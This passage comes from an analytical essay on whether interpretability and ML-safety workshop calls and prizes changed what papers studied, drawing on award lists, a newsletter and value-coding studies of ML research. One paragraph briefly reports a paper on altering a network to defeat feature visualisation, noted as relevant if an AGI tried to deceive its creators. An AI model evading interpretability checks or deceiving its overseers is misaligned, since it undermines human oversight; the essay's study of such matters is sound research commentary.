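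First prize went to "The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models", which is about how models represent concepts. Third prize went to a paper testing the hypothesis that circuits produce particular behaviours. By the rule used for WHI, both aim to learn about networks. The other three were about methods. One introduced a way to read information from activations, and another used models of board games to measure progress in dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders. The last, "Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects", aims to criticise the misuse of causal interpretation in the field, according to fxnnxc in *Review on causality for mechanistic interpretability in ICML 2024*.

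All five winning papers fit the call's topics very well, particularly "basic science" and evaluating existing techniques. The organisers had told authors that reviewers would judge originality, technical strength and relevance to the topics. They didn't ask reviewers to consider whether a paper would make models safer to rely on and, unsurprisingly, the winning papers don't show that they would.

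All five papers are arguably useful for safety, because nobody can detect undesirable behaviour with unreliable instruments, so checking the instruments comes first. But this reasonable argument applies to almost any competent paper on the subject, in which case the stated motivation doesn't help to predict what people will study. The five winners are also a small and unusual sample of the 93, and the rest may well have included more applied work.

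### Did the existential-risk prizes change what authors wrote?

The organisers of the ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022 stated an aim and also offered $50,000 for explaining how a paper relates to existential risk, so if calls can influence authors at all, this one should have.

Some authors did write such explanations, but the practice was older than the prizes. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (June 2022) has an appendix in which the authors answered a standard questionnaire about existential risk. They wrote that better forecasts could help political leaders settle questions of fact and could lower the risk of conflict, which might otherwise speed up the use of AI in weapons. There are many steps between building a forecasting program and preventing a war, and one could construct a similar chain for nearly any useful paper.

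*The Expertise Problem* (2022), which came out in November, after the workshop's deadline, answered the same questionnaire more informatively. Its authors worked on reward modelling, in which a program learns to predict people's judgements and then supplies the reward for training another program. They admitted that reward modelling had made language models much more capable and might "plausibly contribute to hastening transformative AI and x-risk". They expected the overall effect to be good but were unsure. It is unclear whether they hoped for a prize, but the form's space for doubts evidently led them to write down a reason against their own research.

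The workshop papers show little sign of the prizes' influence. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter from that week, has one- or two-sentence summaries of 15 papers that its writers found especially interesting. Several were about adversarial attacks or unfamiliar data, and two were about interpretability. None of the summaries mentions existential risk. The closest is the summary of a paper showing that someone can alter a network to defeat feature visualisation, a method for picturing what parts of the network respond to. The newsletter's writers thought this might matter if an AGI tried to deceive its creators.

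In another case, the safety motive in the newsletter is missing from the paper's abstract. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed people arguments for a right and a wrong answer, followed by counter-arguments. These people did no better than people who saw no arguments. The researchers justified the work by saying that text from language models is unreliable. The newsletter's writers took the result as a reason to doubt debate as an alignment strategy.

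One of the best-paper awards went to a method for stopping programs from causing side effects while they do a task, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*.

The prizes probably led to some extra paragraphs and appendices. There is no good evidence that they changed what anyone studied, and they were announced so close to the deadline that they could hardly have done so. A proper test would compare drafts from before the announcement with the submitted versions.

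### Studies that read more than titles

Outside interpretability, researchers have coded the reasons in machine learning papers much more carefully. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, took 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and recorded how far the authors connected the project to a need in society:

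| Justification | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No mention of a societal need | 68% |
| Mentioned but not justified | 17% |
| Somewhat justified | 11% |
| Rigorously justified | 4% |

Only two of the 100 papers mentioned that the work might do harm. Two people independently coded 40% of the papers. Their agreement was substantial, at 0.60 and 0.79 on the two scales, where 1 is perfect agreement.

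This is a useful baseline for the workshops. If two-thirds of the most influential papers in machine learning contain no social purpose, a WHI paper without one is normal for the field. The baseline also makes the admission in *The Expertise Problem* look more unusual. However, it covers only highly cited conference papers and ends in 2019, so its percentages are not directly comparable with a count of workshop titles.

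Birhane and colleagues also tried keyword searches and simple classifiers, and found that these miss subtle statements and favour values that are easy to spot. Later researchers have automated the work anyway, to cover more papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) covers only abstracts, and leaves introductions, full papers, and links between values and funding for future work.

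The closest study of interpretability is *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from recent NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution and 76% claimed to demonstrate some concrete impact, but only 11% included a user study.

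The 76% can't be compared directly with Birhane's 32% because the two figures measure different things. The question about impact gave debugging and better model performance as examples, so a paper could qualify without mentioning any need in society. The researchers also checked only 25 of the language model's answers against their own judgement. Of these, 22 matched, which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The finding about user studies is fairly reliable, since it is easy to tell whether a paper has one and the share of papers that did was close to 11% at every conference.

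The gap between aims and papers may come partly from how reviewers choose. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), conferences can accept interpretability papers for the novelty of the method alone, without a demonstration of its use. The 2024 workshop's criteria fit this description. Even a paper that demonstrates a use may not serve the aim well. Sharkey and colleagues quote Krishnan's objection that solving a fairness or safety problem needn't involve interpretability at all, so a paper with the right aim also has to improve on methods that don't use interpretability.

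Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners what they had wanted from explanations in a recent project, allowing several answers. Twenty wanted to increase trust, twenty to understand patterns in data, eighteen to debug a model, and only three to comply with regulations. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check whether an explanation was any good. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), most motives fell into a category that combines building trust with complying with the law, though users' trust was also a common goal on its own. Both groups were small, and people who like explanations may have been more likely to take part. Still, their goals resemble the reasons in the workshop calls of 2016 to 2019 more closely than the papers do.
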